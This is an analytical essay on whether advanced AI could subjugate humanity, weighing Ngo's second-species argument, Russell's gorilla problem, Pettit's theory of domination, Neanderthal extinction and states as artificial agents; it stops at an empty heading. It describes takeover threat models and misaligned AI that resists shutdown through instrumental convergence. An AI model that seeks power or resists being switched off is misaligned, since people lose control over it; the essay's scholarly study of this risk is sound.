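# Could advanced AI subjugate humanity, and would it be the first time in history?

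## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as planning, writing, proving theorems and running a business. People close to the field have wondered almost since it began whether such machines might one day be in charge. Some researchers, historians and company leaders now go further and hold that humanity faces, for the first time, a form of intelligence able to dominate it. Some critics expect machines to remain tools of whoever owns them. Others think states and corporations have ruled us in much this way for centuries, and still others think that even a hostile machine would find it worthwhile to bargain with us.

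In one breath the claim sounds like a single proposition. It contains four, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. AI is a new form of intelligence.
2. It could subjugate humans.
3. It would.
4. Nothing like this has happened before.

A chess program has a strange new sort of intelligence and threatens nobody, so AI can be new without being dangerous. It could also be dangerous without being very intelligent. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a large animal without being cleverer than it in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI system might also have the power to rule and never use it. Someone who accepts that AI could and would subjugate humanity may still deny that this would be a first, on the grounds that the Spanish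 conquest of the Aztecs was similar. Evidence for one part of the claim may therefore not bear on the others. When an AI agent breaks into a real computer system during a test, that is evidence about what AI could do and perhaps about what it would do, but not about whether there is a historical precedent.

### Intelligence, power and goals

Most of the debate uses a definition of intelligence that does not require consciousness, feeling or any likeness to people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gives the standard version in *If We Succeed* (2022). An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot, a company, a nation or even a thermostat. It is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The definition draws on an old method of choosing between actions. For each action, the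 agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. The rational choice is the action with the highest total.

Companies and nations already meet this definition, so AI would not be the first intelligent agent that isn't a human being. If AI is new, it must be because of something more specific, such as computers' advantages over people in speed, memory and input bandwidth.

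In the same framework, power is the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of others' objectives and actions. Intelligence usually helps with that, but a brilliant prisoner still has very little power.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell agrees about the dimensions. He contrasts search engines, which have superb memories but cannot plan, with chess programs, which are the other way round, and he expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people. But he does not find this reassuring. In *Many Experts Say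 We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, yet survive only because we let them. That seems right, but it leaves open which abilities would decide a contest for control.

In current discussions of AI, "agent" has a narrower meaning than Russell's. It means something that pursues goals by choosing its own actions, as opposed to a tool that someone uses. A program that translates a letter on request is a tool, but the same program is an agent if someone gives it an email account, a budget and a week to raise a shop's sales.

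An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. In Russell's account, the harmful objective comes from people rather than from some private motive of the machine. Nobody can write down completely and correctly what they want, and a competent machine pursues what they wrote. Such a machine would also resist being switched off, even with no wish to live, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek resources, power and survival.

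This is the main argument for moving from "could" to "would", and its strength depends on how closely real systems resemble single-minded pursuers of a fixed goal. Russell himself wants engineers to instead build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from what people do. Under his assumptions, such a machine never has a reason to stop someone from switching it off.

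### Subjugation, disempowerment and extinction

Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish between several bad outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One camp expects superintelligent AI to escape human control, and the paper describes the result as extinction or "permanent disempowerment" in one place and as extinction or "permanent subjugation" in another. This report needs to separate these outcomes because they are different conditions and different evidence bears on each, though grouping them may do no harm in a survey of opinion.

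Subjugation is a lasting condition in which one party rules another and the ruled cannot end that rule. The ruled stay alive, so human extinction caused by an AI system would not count as subjugation. Disempowerment is a broader term for the loss of human influence over the future, whether by force or gradually, and it does not require a ruler. Russell describes a future in which people grow feebler as machines take over the management of civilisation, much as E. M. Forster imagined in a 1909 story. A takeover is an event in which a group or an AI system gains control of a society against the will of those who previously controlled it. Subjugation may follow a takeover, but it could also follow many separate choices that people made for convenience. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs that nobody can reverse any longer.

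Critch and Krueger wanted a term for the point of no return that did not depend on AI systems being superintelligent, or even being agents. They call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people then living could stop or reverse the change. The change counts as unstoppable only if people could not stop it even if they all suddenly agreed that it should stop, and steering it in a different direction does not count as stopping it. Cars have changed the landscape a great deal, but they are far from prepotent because drivers and manufacturers could in principle give them up.

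Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities, any one of which could be enough to make a system prepotent. The system might outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. It might copy itself and consume resources faster than civilisation can respond. Or it might have the social skill to talk nations into giving up control of their resources. For this last ability, they cite the Holocaust, which one man's words did much to bring about.

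They call a prepotent system misaligned only if humanity could not survive it. They chose survival as the threshold because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. By this definition, a system that ruled a living humanity for ever would be prepotent but not misaligned, although most people would say that something had gone badly wrong.

Critch and Krueger also give a reason to doubt that an AI catastrophe would end in subjugation. Humans need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, oxygen, water and food, and machines do not. A system that transformed the Earth without regard to those needs would probably kill everyone, just as conditions on a randomly chosen planet would. If so, lasting subjugation is less likely than either people keeping control or people dying out. But the argument depends heavily on the comparison with a random planet. Companies do not choose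 AI systems at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care in building them would be enough to keep people alive.

### Domination without harm

Ruling requires action, but philosophers use the word "domination" for a relation that can exist even when the powerful party does nothing. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, takes the idea from the Roman contrast between the slave, who depends on a master's will, and the free citizen, who doesn't. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) says that an agent dominates a person's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker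 speak at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but still lacks liberty, because the choice to speak remains subject to the employer's will.

Pettit thinks such power warrants serious complaint only when it is over the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, or moving house. People are secure enough in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

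Victims of domination need not know about it, but the dominating agent must know that it has the means to interfere, since otherwise it could not use them at will. Pettit also distinguishes domination from the risk of it. If an agent exists that could interfere with you now, you are under its power, however unlikely it is to act. If such an agent might merely come to exist, or an existing one might gain the means, you face a risk, and you should worry about it in proportion to its probability. On this view, the prospect of an all-powerful AI dominates nobody today. Domination would begin when a system acquired such power and recognized that it had it, whatever the system wanted. Anyone who objects to domination as such would therefore have a complaint as soon as that system could subjugate humanity, whether or not it would.

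In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs the world's courts, police, power grid and food supply. It is competent and kind. Nobody goes hungry, trials are fair, and the system has never punished a critic. No vote, strike or sabotage could remove it. A woman writes a pamphlet calling for its removal. She could publish it under her own name, publish it anonymously, or keep quiet. She publishes it under her own name, and the system delivers the copies.

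For Pettit, the system dominates her because it could have deleted the pamphlet, fined her, or lied to her about how many people read it, and only its own will prevented it. She could speak only because it let her. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". In Persuasion, Pettit gave a historical parallel. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the American colonists hated, but in an associated act declared its right to tax them in that way whenever it wished. The colonists complained of having a master, even a kindly one.

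Other philosophers would say the machine in the pamphlet case did not dominate anyone, because it neither interfered with anyone nor abused its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes their views. Marilyn Friedman counts only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination, and Eva Kittay holds that unequal power dominates only when someone abuses it. Another critic, Katz, imagines that Columbus had sailed around the edges of the New World without landing. Europeans would have had the same power to destroy the peoples there, yet it would be strange to call that European domination.

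These critics worry, with reason, that if the bare capacity to interfere counts as domination, then every nurse dominates her patients and every strong man his neighbours, and the complaint loses its force. Pettit's defenders can reply that a wife who manages her husband's temper by flattery and avoidance may never suffer interference, so a theory that counts only actual interference would find nothing wrong in their home. They can also say that a capacity counts only when its holder could use it without penalty, so laws against cruelty do reduce the power of nurses and husbands. This second reply is the one that matters for the AI ruler, because the ruler in the example is itself the courts, and no separate court could penalize it.

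According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and his allies deny that self-restraint even reduces domination, so on their view an AI's makers could not solve the problem just by making it kind. Outside checks do reduce domination, and an inner block might too, in the extreme case where it disables the agent as a deep neurosis would. A system whose training had left it unable to interfere with people might therefore not dominate them, while a system that could interfere but was reliably disposed not to still would. Telling the two apart by observation would be very hard, since both would behave well.

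Philosophers also disagree about who or what can dominate. Pettit says only agents can, including groups that act as a unit. Others think structures can dominate too, and the encyclopedia's closest example to AI is a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads, cuts hours and dismisses workers, who usually cannot contest its decisions. Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, thinks the deeper complaint is about being beneath another *person*, which he calls subordination. He thinks that ranking an individual below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake". If the same is true of machines, an AI ruler could dominate people but could not subordinate them in Kolodny's sense.

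Slavery is a narrower and much harsher condition than subjugation or domination. Orlando Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), which compares slave societies across history, defines it by three features: the master's power rests on violence, the slave has lost all recognised ties to parents, ancestors and children, and the slave has no honour that others must respect. The woman with the pamphlet lives under subjugation because she cannot end the system's rule, and for Pettit she also lives under domination. She is not a slave in Patterson's sense, because she keeps her family and her good name and nobody has used violence against her, although the system runs the police. People who warn that AI will "enslave" humanity are therefore predicting something much worse than her situation.

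### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines might rule people kindly is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, using the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that people were building the machines that would succeed them in the supremacy of the earth. People would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to us, and would probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their present wild state. The machines would treat people well because they would need them for feeding, repair and help with reproduction, at least until they could reproduce unaided. Butler nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. He was at least half joking, but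 he recognized that a person might expect the machines to treat people well and still object to being ruled by them.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, took up the subject in two talks in 1951. In one he supposed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible, and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Russell believes that Turing had in mind machines with fixed and misaligned objectives. That reading is generous, because Turing gave simpler reasons, namely that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In the other talk he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He evidently did not share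 Kolodny's concern about a category mistake.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. Later writers often quote this passage as a warning, but Gizmodo pointed out that they tend to omit two of Good's points. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention man need ever make only on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument that AI could far surpass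 human intelligence therefore left open whether it would subjugate humanity.

### AI in December 2026

Much of what these writers had to imagine now exists. According to METR, a testing organisation whose figures Amadori and colleagues report, AI systems in February 2025 could complete tasks on their own that take a person about 15 minutes. The leading models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No public model is superintelligent in practically every field, as Bostrom's definition requires. None is prepotent either, because people could still turn the machines off if they all agreed to do it. Methods for giving these systems the goals their makers intend, and for noticing when that has failed, remain imperfect.

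## The case from other species: gorillas and Neanderthals

No machine has ever ruled a society, so there is no precedent for people living under something far more intelligent than they are. Researchers who expect AI to take control usually reason from other animals instead. Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than lions, yet we decide what happens to nearly every other large species on Earth, and the obvious explanation is that we are more intelligent. If that is right, building something more intelligent than ourselves looks unwise.

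### The gorilla problem

Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow". The problem is whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence.

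Katja Grace and colleagues break the argument into steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk). When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it because they have greater cognitive abilities. So if a new "species" appears whose abilities exceed ours, we will lose control of the future to it. The last step is that AI will be that species.

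People endangered gorillas in pursuit of timber, farmland and meat, without needing to hate them. In recent decades conservationists have protected mountain gorillas well enough for their numbers to grow, but that was also a human decision, and the gorillas could do nothing if we reversed it. If Pettit's idea of domination extends to animals, we dominate gorillas even where we treat them well. It is less clear that we have subjugated them, because we mostly ignore wild gorillas and never give most of them anything like an order. They are a good example of disempowerment, but only a loose one of life under a government of machines.

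### Ngo's four premises

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to make a more careful argument than the comparison with apes. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of mental tasks that people can. Ngo argues that humans control the world because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems, he argues, will eventually be better than us at the tasks we rely on to keep that control. If they do not want to obey us, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'".

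Ngo calls this the second-species argument, and he admits that the short form relies on vague concepts and intuitions. He therefore split it into four premises, and argued that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance that all four will come true:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
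3. By default, those goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

By "more intelligent" he means much better at using general thinking skills to understand the world, which excludes narrow tools such as pocket calculators. He expects AI systems to have goals of their own because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and because goals learned on small tasks will sometimes generalise into bigger ones. For example, a system trained to keep one warehouse stocked might end up trying to keep a whole company's shelves full for years. He expects the goals to be the wrong ones because human desires are complicated and our tools for shaping an AI system's goals are poor. AI systems would then gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. How likely this is depends on how fast AI develops, how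 transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them, and how well people cooperate.

Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI. He is less confident that misaligned agents would gain control, less confident still that the systems will be misaligned, and least confident that they will have large-scale goals of their own. Each judgment assumes that the earlier premises in the argument are true. Since the argument needs all four premises, the weakest one matters most. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a probability of 95%, large-scale goals 60%, misalignment 70% and control 80% (invented numbers, not Ngo's). The product is about 32%. Cutting the figure for large-scale goals to 20% lowers it to about 11%.

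Another reason I think the premise about goals matters most is that the comparison with animals assumes it without stating it. Humans displaced other species through both intelligence and what Ngo calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". An equally intelligent species that wanted nothing would have left gorillas alone. Natural selection produced that drive in every animal, but nobody knows whether training produces it in machines. Ngo concedes that his reasoning about AI goals may be too anthropomorphic, though he adds that it is hard to see how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

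Events since 2020 have shown that companies will build AI agents on purpose, because customers will pay for software that finishes a job by itself. It is much harder to tell whether these agents have goals that go beyond the job or outlast it. If instrumental convergence holds, they might be dangerous even without such goals.

In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument from other species to two sentences. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump for when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Because the premise already assumes that AGIs would be more powerful than humans, this short version offers nothing to persuade anyone who doubts that intelligence brings power. Carlsmith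 also regrets that the story presents a new kind of mind mainly as a threat, when people might also meet it with curiosity or as a fellow creature.

### Babies, cats and voters

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, relies less on gorillas than on the rarity of cases in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. In an early form of the argument, which the writer Ian Leslie quotes, Hinton said he knew of none. By December 2024 he had found one, a mother controlled by her baby. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that this is "the only model we have", according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," and he wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into it, so that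 it protects people because it cares about them.

Hinton made the same claim about babies in an interview with Zhao (2025) that December. He put it more mildly in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said only that nature has few cases of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He compared human supervision of superintelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

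Otherwise his warnings have become more urgent. In September he said that even a very benevolent superintelligent AI would often take control away from us, because that is how to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he said that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he complained to Channel 4 News that people put far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

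Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk without predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, but a rough estimate doesn't make the underlying argument wrong. Hinton himself called the number a "wild guess" in April 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, though he was then estimating the chance that AI would take over, which is a different event from extinction.

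A baby is a poor example of control. It can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and which doctor sees it. The same is largely true of house cats, another popular example, whose owners open the door for them on demand but can also have them neutered. Babies and cats have influence because a stronger party cares about them, and that party still makes the final decisions.

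Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Being ruled by something you cannot dismiss is subjugation, so the outcome he hopes for is a gentle form of what others fear. At the same conference in Las Vegas, Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, called his idea the wrong way to frame the matter and said nobody should ever have to give up their dignity, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*.

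Two Guardian readers offered other counterexamples in Withers and Burt (2025), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*. Rachel Withers pointed to coronaviruses, which have no intelligence and still changed how billions of people lived. A virus can disrupt us, but it doesn't steer anyone towards a goal. George Burt's examples of slavery and political oppression are better, because slaveholders and dictators have not needed to be cleverer than the people they oppress. Since the two sides are about equally intelligent, though, these cases mostly show that weapons and organisation decide who rules when neither side has a large advantage in intelligence.

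Voters' control over experts is a harder case for Hinton. In a democracy, people who know little about monetary policy or epidemiology can vote out a government full of people who know a great deal. Shareholders can dismiss managers, and patients can sue surgeons. This works because the less informed have help from courts, auditors, a free press and rival experts who are glad to expose each other's mistakes, and because experts are people who need wages and can go to prison. Nobody has tried such arrangements across a gap as wide as the one between a child and an adult, let alone a wider one.

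Louis XIV of France is a partial exception. He became king in 1643 at the age of four. His mother, Anne of Austria, ruled as regent with her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, and his own wishes counted for very little, which supports Hinton. But law and custom protected his claim to the throne when he could not have defended it himself, and after Mazarin died in 1661 he took charge in person. The comparison with AI is limited because Louis grew up, and there is no reason to expect people to catch up with superintelligent machines in the same way.

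### Brains or culture?

More intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. One objection AI Impacts lists is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't clearly dominated them in any sense.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes an objection much like Kevin Kelly's, that minds do not all fit on one scale. It argues that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a brilliant result on one kind of test tells us little about other kinds. This is a reason to distrust the picture of AI climbing past the chimpanzee, then the village idiot, then Einstein, but not a reason to think that a strange intelligence would be weak.

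An advantage in intelligence may also be temporary. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that has produced threats to the survival of its own species. If so, intelligence may be a poor strategy over millions of years. That would do little to help gorillas, because a species can dominate others extensively before it destroys itself.

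One of the best-known experiments on what humans have that other animals lack compared small children with apes. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Some tested understanding of the physical world, such as following a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to reach something. Others tested social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, or understanding a pointing finger.

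| | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The toddlers did no better than the chimpanzees on space, quantity and cause, but they were about twice as good at learning from others and understanding them. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved a special talent for acquiring culture, which makes us better at everything else. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the experimenters were human, so the apes had to read another species' signals and the children did not. This difference probably exaggerates the social gap, but it doesn't explain why the physical scores were so close. However, the children were two years old, and human brains still grow a lot after that age.

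In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this kind of evidence to argue that humans succeed because groups accumulate know-how over generations, not because individuals are especially good at working out how to survive. Much of that know-how is beyond what any one person could have invented, and many of its users cannot explain it. His best evidence comes from lost explorers, whose intelligence and schooling were little use without local knowledge. In 1861 the Australian expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it in the full traditional way, and grew weaker even as they ate. Burke and Wills died. The remaining man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

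Critics of the species argument can argue that if accumulated culture gave humans control of the Earth, a single machine would not gain control through brilliance alone, any more than a physicist would thrive alone at Cooper Creek. Much of what keeps a civilisation going is also not written down. A system could read everything ever published about making steel and still lack a furnace, ore, and workers who can tell from the metal's colour when to pour.

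On balance, though, I think Henrich's argument makes AI look more formidable. Unlike the first humans, AI systems start with a culture, because companies train them on a large part of everything people have written down. They can also pass on what they learn much faster than we do. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, many copies can work through different material at once and pool the adjustments, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. A surgeon can't transfer ten years of training to an apprentice this way. Copies already working for customers mostly have to share what they find through text, as people do, but they read and write far faster.

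Ngo therefore expects copying, cultural learning and AI systems' improvement of each other to matter a great deal as AI moves from human level to superintelligence. According to Goldberg (2026), Hinton has named as one danger that AI will take over because it is "a better form of intelligence". If humans came to dominate the world through their numbers, connections and shared knowledge, a large population of AI agents could have more of all three. The threat would then resemble a rival society, and testing one model at a time would be a poor way to measure its strength.

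Advanced AI would be an odd sort of rival, though, and "second species" is a less exact description of it than it sounds. Gorillas and humans never shared a language, whereas AI systems learned theirs from us, along with our laws, arguments and ideas of decency. They would also depend, at least at first, on power stations and chip factories that people run. These differences don't guarantee that AI systems would behave well.

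### Gorillas did not design humans

Probably the biggest difference between the two cases is that we have a say in what AI will be like, while gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Carlsmith makes the same point about another popular comparison, the arrival of powerful aliens, noting that "we get to build the aliens in question". In its retelling of the gorilla problem, the Taipei Times (2024) contrasts ancestors who gave rise to a cleverer species by pure chance with people who are developing one deliberately.

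Russell replies that people can make something on purpose and still not get what they want. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he compares giving a machine a goal to asking a genie for wishes, where the third wish often has to undo the first two. He doubts that engineers could keep a superintelligent machine behind a firewall, because nobody has yet made a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. But he thinks humans could solve his gorilla problem, though not easily, by building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

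Much depends on how far developers actually design today's AI systems. They choose the training material and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting goals line by line. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to invent. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. Field reports that Hinton and Christiano called this method a temporary band-aid at the Toronto lectures. Hinton said that a system that produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals they intended. Training a system this way is more like breeding an animal than designing a bridge, because a breeder has real influence over the result but cannot fully predict it.

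More intelligence might help with part of the problem. Ma recounts Hinton's example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a very smart one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. However, an AI could understand what its makers meant without caring about it, just as most of us understand what a gorilla wants but don't necessarily care.

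The objection seriously weakens the gorilla problem as a prediction. The case then depends on Ngo's premise that misalignment is the default, which the history of apes cannot support because apes never tried to align anything. People also have options that gorillas never had. They can test an AI system before they release it, stop making it, or make a different one. Studying gorillas won't show whether people will use those options while several companies are racing each other.

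### The Neanderthals

Gorillas are so unlike us that almost any theory of human success can explain their defeat. Neanderthals are a harder test because their brains were about as large as ours, and they made complex stone tools, used fire, hunted big animals and cared for their injured. Nick Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had flicked humanity's off switch, since both had reasons to. His answer, quoted by AI Impacts, is that we are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them. That is convincing for chimpanzees, but applying it to Neanderthals assumes that we outwitted them, and archaeologists disagree about whether we did.

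*Homo sapiens* had reached central Europe by about 45,000 years ago. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Tom Higham and colleagues, 2014) dated material from 40 sites between Spain and Russia. It found that Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with *Homo sapiens* for between 2,600 and 5,400 years.

The two populations also had children together, though we cannot tell from DNA whether these unions were friendly. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry roughly 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi et al., 2024) traced most of it to a single long period of mixing between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. A man who lived in what is now Romania around 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back.

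Researchers have several explanations for what happened next:

- **Superior ability.** *Homo sapiens* may have had better weapons, wider trading networks or more flexible minds. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed the archaeological evidence for many such claims and found that it did not show Neanderthals to be cognitively inferior.
- **Small numbers.** Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated small Neanderthal populations that suffered from inbreeding, a shortage of mates and ordinary bad luck. Neanderthals faced a considerable risk of extinction even if they were identical to modern humans in ability and had no competition from them.
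- **Steady migration.** Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) modelled two equally capable species, one of which kept receiving newcomers from Africa. The species with the reinforcements eventually replaced the other by chance alone.
- **Competition for food.** Axel Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, found that abrupt changes of climate could not explain the disappearance in his model. He got a realistic result only when he made *Homo sapiens* better at exploiting scarce food.

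Simulations of this kind show what could have happened, and two with opposite assumptions can both succeed. The explanations are also compatible, since even a slight disadvantage in finding food would do more harm to a small and scattered population. The evidence does not support a simple story in which the more intelligent species met the less intelligent one and took over.

An earlier meeting makes that story even harder to believe. *Homo sapiens* lived at the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, around 100,000 years ago. They seem to have died out or left, and Neanderthals lived in the region afterwards. Our species had much the same brain then as when it later reached Europe, so what changed in between was more likely its numbers, technology or social ties. That fits Henrich's view of human success well. It also means that two about equally intelligent species can meet more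 than once, with different results.

The Neanderthals are a partial precedent for humanity losing its place to AI. Hinton told Lazarus that this is the first time in human history that we are on the brink of developing something smarter than ourselves. The Neanderthal case doesn't contradict him, because Neanderthals did not develop us and we may not have been smarter than they were. But it does show that one human-grade intelligence has already displaced another, perhaps too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

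The Neanderthals died out, and some of their descendants were absorbed into *Homo sapiens*, but this does not look like subjugation. Archaeologists have found no sign that *Homo sapiens* governed Neanderthals, took tribute from them or kept them as slaves, although most such arrangements would leave little trace after 40,000 years. Small bands of foragers would have found it very hard to rule another people for long, because those people could walk away. Ruling large numbers of people against their will takes food stores, records, soldiers and officials, which humans did not have until they built states.

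## The case that states and corporations already rule us

A state is not a person, but it taxes, conscripts and imprisons people, and it carries on after its founders have died. Large companies came later, and they too outlive their founders. Some political theorists and writers conclude that humans made powerful artificial agents centuries ago and have lived under them ever since. If so, AI would not be the first such agent to rule us, and we should be able to learn something about it from the history of states and companies.

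### Hobbes's artificial man

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by suggesting that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. He then described the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people make for their own protection. In his comparison, sovereignty is the soul, judges and officials are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, and civil war is death. He argued that people create the state by agreeing with one another to hand the right to govern themselves to one man or assembly, and to treat whatever that ruler does as their own act.

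In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (the same Pettit who wrote on domination) argue that some organisations have goals of their own. If so, "France wants a trade deal" may be more than a figure of speech for what some French ministers want. List and Pettit call an organisation that holds goals and acts on them as a unit a group agent. Much of their argument rests on a puzzle about voting.

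Suppose a mining company has three directors. All three agree that the company should build a new dam if the old one is cracked and the company can afford a replacement, and not otherwise. They vote on each question.

| | Is the old dam cracked? | Can the company afford a new one? | Should it build one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
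| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building the dam and then votes against building it. To act coherently, the company has to overrule the majority on at least one of these questions. If it lets the votes on the two reasons decide, it will build the dam even though two of the three directors oppose it.

Ann, at least, agrees with that decision. But suppose there is a third condition, that there is time to finish before the rains, and only Ann doubts it. Each condition still has two votes out of three, but every director now opposes building because each doubts a different condition. If the company follows the votes on the conditions, it will set out to build a dam that no director wants.

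Better voting rules do not fully solve this. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method of combining opinions can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it accepts any consistent set of opinions members hold, counts all members equally and treats all propositions alike. To stay consistent, an organisation has to give up one of those conditions, and its official view can then differ from its members' views.

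That is very different from rule by an alien mind, though. Ann, Ben and Cara can notice the absurd result and vote again, and the dam won't be built unless people pour the concrete. List and Pettit accept that a group can act only through its members.

### Slow AI and the first singularity

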